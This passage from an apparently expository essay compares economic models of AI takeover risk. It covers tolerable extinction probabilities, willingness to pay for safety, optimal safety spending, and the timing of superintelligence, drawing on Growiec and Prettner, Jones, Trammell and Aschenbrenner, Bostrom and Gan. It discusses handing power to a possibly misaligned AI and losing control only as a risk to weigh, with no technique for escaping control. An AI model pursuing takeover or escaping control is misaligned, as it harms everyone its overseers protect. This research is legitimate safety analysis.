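If AI under human direction could raise growth to 10% a year, instead of the 1.75% assumed so far, the takeover would add less to welfare. The tolerable risk would then be 1 minus the ratio of welfare at 10% growth to welfare at 30%.

| Growth without a takeover | θ = 1.5, subsistence at $1 | θ = 1.5, subsistence at $1,000 | θ = 1, subsistence at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75% | 0.28% | 9% | 45% |
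| 5% | 0.17% | 5.7% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.10% | 3.1% | 32% |

With θ = 1.5, raising growth from 1.75% to 10% provides about two thirds of the benefit of raising it to 30%. The further rise from 10% to 30% adds less because people would already be approaching the ceiling on utility quickly. If AI can bring 10% growth without a takeover, the further rise justifies only about a third of the risk that the original comparison suggests.

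### What it is worth paying to remove the risk

If society cannot avoid the gamble, it may still be able to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption people would give up every year, for ever, to turn a risky takeover into certain cornucopia. They do this for θ = 1, because the answer for higher values is nearly everything. With log utility, the share that people keep is

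e^(−ρ · ΔW)

where ΔW is the welfare that the risk destroys. (The formula in the paper measures this loss from welfare without a takeover, but the published results match only if the loss is measured from cornucopia.) For a probability p of immediate extinction, the loss is p · W_A, and the share simplifies to

e^(−p · (ln C₀ + g/ρ))

In the central case, ln C₀ is 10.8 and g/ρ is 10. People would therefore give up 87.5% of their consumption to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction, leaving them with e^(−2.08), or 12.5%. If there were also a 10% chance of extinction 50 years later, they would give up 93.9% to avoid both risks. They would give up 92% to avoid certain extinction after 100 years. Even if the immediate and delayed risks were only 1% each, they would give up 25% to avoid both.

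The subsistence level affects these prices much less than it affects the tolerable risk. With subsistence at $1,000, ln C₀ falls to 3.9 but g/ρ stays at 10, and the price of removing a 10% risk falls only from 87.5% to 75%. With θ = 1.5, that price falls from 99.99% to 96%.

The payments are possible because they come out of an economy that grows by 30% a year, fast enough for consumption to grow eightfold in seven years. Giving up 87.5% of consumption for ever is therefore the same as delaying the whole growth path by seven years. In an economy that grew by 1.75% a year, the same sacrifice would equal a delay of 119 years. The 87.5% is a good measure of how much safety is worth to people who are about to become extremely rich, but it does not mean that today's society should spend most of its income on AI safety.

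The price also doesn't measure how much safety the money would buy. Growiec and Prettner compare it with estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020 and had about 400 people working on alignment in 2022, and they call the underinvestment "colossal". That conclusion follows only if extra spending reduces the risk.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) adds this condition to the model. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The remaining life of an average American is worth about $10 million. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

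The result is high even though it counts only people alive today. Jones compares it with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those it threatened. Including one future generation as large as the present one raises optimal spending to 29.5% of GDP.

Spending nothing can also be right. Jones shows that this is the case, approximately, when

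ξ · T · V < 1

ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and V is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, in years of GDP. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were five times less effective, it would be 0.6, and the money would do more good elsewhere. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%.

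One per cent of world output is now more than $1 trillion a year, over 20,000 times the 2020 estimate of safety spending. Unless safety research hardly works, the case for spending far more on it is therefore strong, even without the extreme figures from the cornucopia comparison.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Extra consumption cannot justify a large risk when utility has a ceiling, but extra years of life can. In a second model, Jones assumes that AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of extinction when people start using it. AI may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

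| θ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once, same death rate | Infinite consumption at once, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With θ at 2 or 3, halving the death rate is worth far more than infinite consumption. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, since both affect the chance of being alive. Most of the effect appears even without growth. A discount rate of 1% and a death rate of 1% together reduce the weight of future utility by 2% a year, so a constant utility of 1 is worth 1/0.02, or 50. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or 66.7. A person would therefore accept up to a 25% existential risk in exchange for halving the death rate.

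The same change would greatly affect the central result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. If longer lives lowered the effective discount rate from 3% to 2.5% after a takeover, the tolerable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 17%, even with subsistence set at a dollar a year.

Growiec and Prettner treat this possibility as a reduction in the risk of extinction from other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that those risks are orders of magnitude smaller than the risk from AI. This is a fair answer about extinction, but Jones's result is about ordinary deaths. In the model, about 1% of people die every year even if humanity survives.

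The disagreement is about whose welfare counts. Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive and keeps the birth rate the same, so a lower death rate also means a larger population. In a simpler example without discounting, a fixed number of people are born each year, so doubling their lifespan doubles the number alive at any time. A planner who maximises total welfare would accept a risk of up to 50% for the longer lifespan, while one who maximises average welfare at each moment, as in the formula behind the 0.28%, would accept none, because that formula doesn't include lifespan.

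Caring more about the future can raise or lower the tolerable risk. Assuming θ = 2 and infinite consumption, Jones lowers the discount rate until the future counts almost fully. If AI does not affect mortality, the tolerable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more future to lose. If AI halves mortality, the tolerable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

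### Is it safer to go faster or to wait?

All these calculations treat the world without a takeover as safe from AI, and most treat it as safe from everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead start from a world that is already dangerous. They distinguish the risk of being at a given stage of technology from the risk of moving to the next one.

Suppose a stage carries an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, perhaps because people can make biological weapons but can't yet defend against them. If passing through this stage takes 100 years, the total risk is 9.5%. Moving twice as fast cuts the total to 4.9%. But if the danger comes from a single experiment that has to happen along the way, the risk is the same whenever the experiment takes place, and the only way to avoid it is to stop permanently.

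Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. In the model, the yearly risk is proportional to

A^α · x^β, with β greater than α

A is the consumption that technology makes possible, and x is the share of it that people allow themselves. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the risk if people keep consuming the same share. If they instead hold consumption where it was and give up the gains for safety, the risk halves. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they choose more safety. The yearly risk therefore first rises and then falls, which the two economists call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern in pollution. In the latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

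This is a good argument against treating stagnation as safe, but it gives limited support to a takeover. Handing power to an AI that might be misaligned is more like the single experiment than the dangerous stage, and doing it sooner leaves less time to prepare. The argument does raise the tolerable risk a little. If the world without a takeover had a one in 3,000 chance of extinction each year, and an aligned AI removed that risk, the limit in the central case would rise from 0.28% to 1.4%.

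Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a much more permissive conclusion by counting only people who are alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as

(1 − p) · 1,400 > 40

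which holds for any risk of extinction below 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. From this point of view, the world without a takeover is not the safe option, since everyone in it dies.

The 97% applies only if the alternative is never to have such medicine. If AI under human control would deliver the same treatments 20 years later, and 2.5% of people die each year until then, the tolerable risk falls to 38%. If the delay is only five years, it falls to 11%. As with growth, most of the case for taking the risk disappears if there is a safe but slower path.

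Bostrom also asks how long to wait if research keeps making AI safer. Waiting costs lives because people die in the meantime, so the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (r + m₀)

m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the death rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table applies this formula to a starting risk of 50%, without discounting.

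| Yearly fall in the risk (continuous rate) | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.7 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 50% | 4.6% | 4.8 years |

The best wait is longest when progress is moderate, because waiting achieves too little when progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is fast. Discounting the future tends to lengthen the wait, because most of the extra years of life are far away. For many settings, Bostrom recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He leaves future generations for later work. Including them could justify much longer delays, since extinction would also prevent all of their lives.

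Nobody knows the rate of safety progress. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies what a regulator can promise without knowing it. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The main scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the risk of losing control of AI at 75% if development runs at full speed for 18 months.

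Gan proposes spending the first months entirely on safety research and then following the original development schedule from that later start. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, which partly offsets the delay. A company that starts a year late can do the research it had planned with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use some of the rest for more safety work. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet the regulator's limits on danger and delay, the risk falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

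An 8% risk would still be almost 30 times the limit for a planner with θ = 1.5 and subsistence at a dollar a year. With subsistence at $1,000, it would be just within the limit. But if AI could also bring 10% growth under human direction, the limit would fall to 3.1%.
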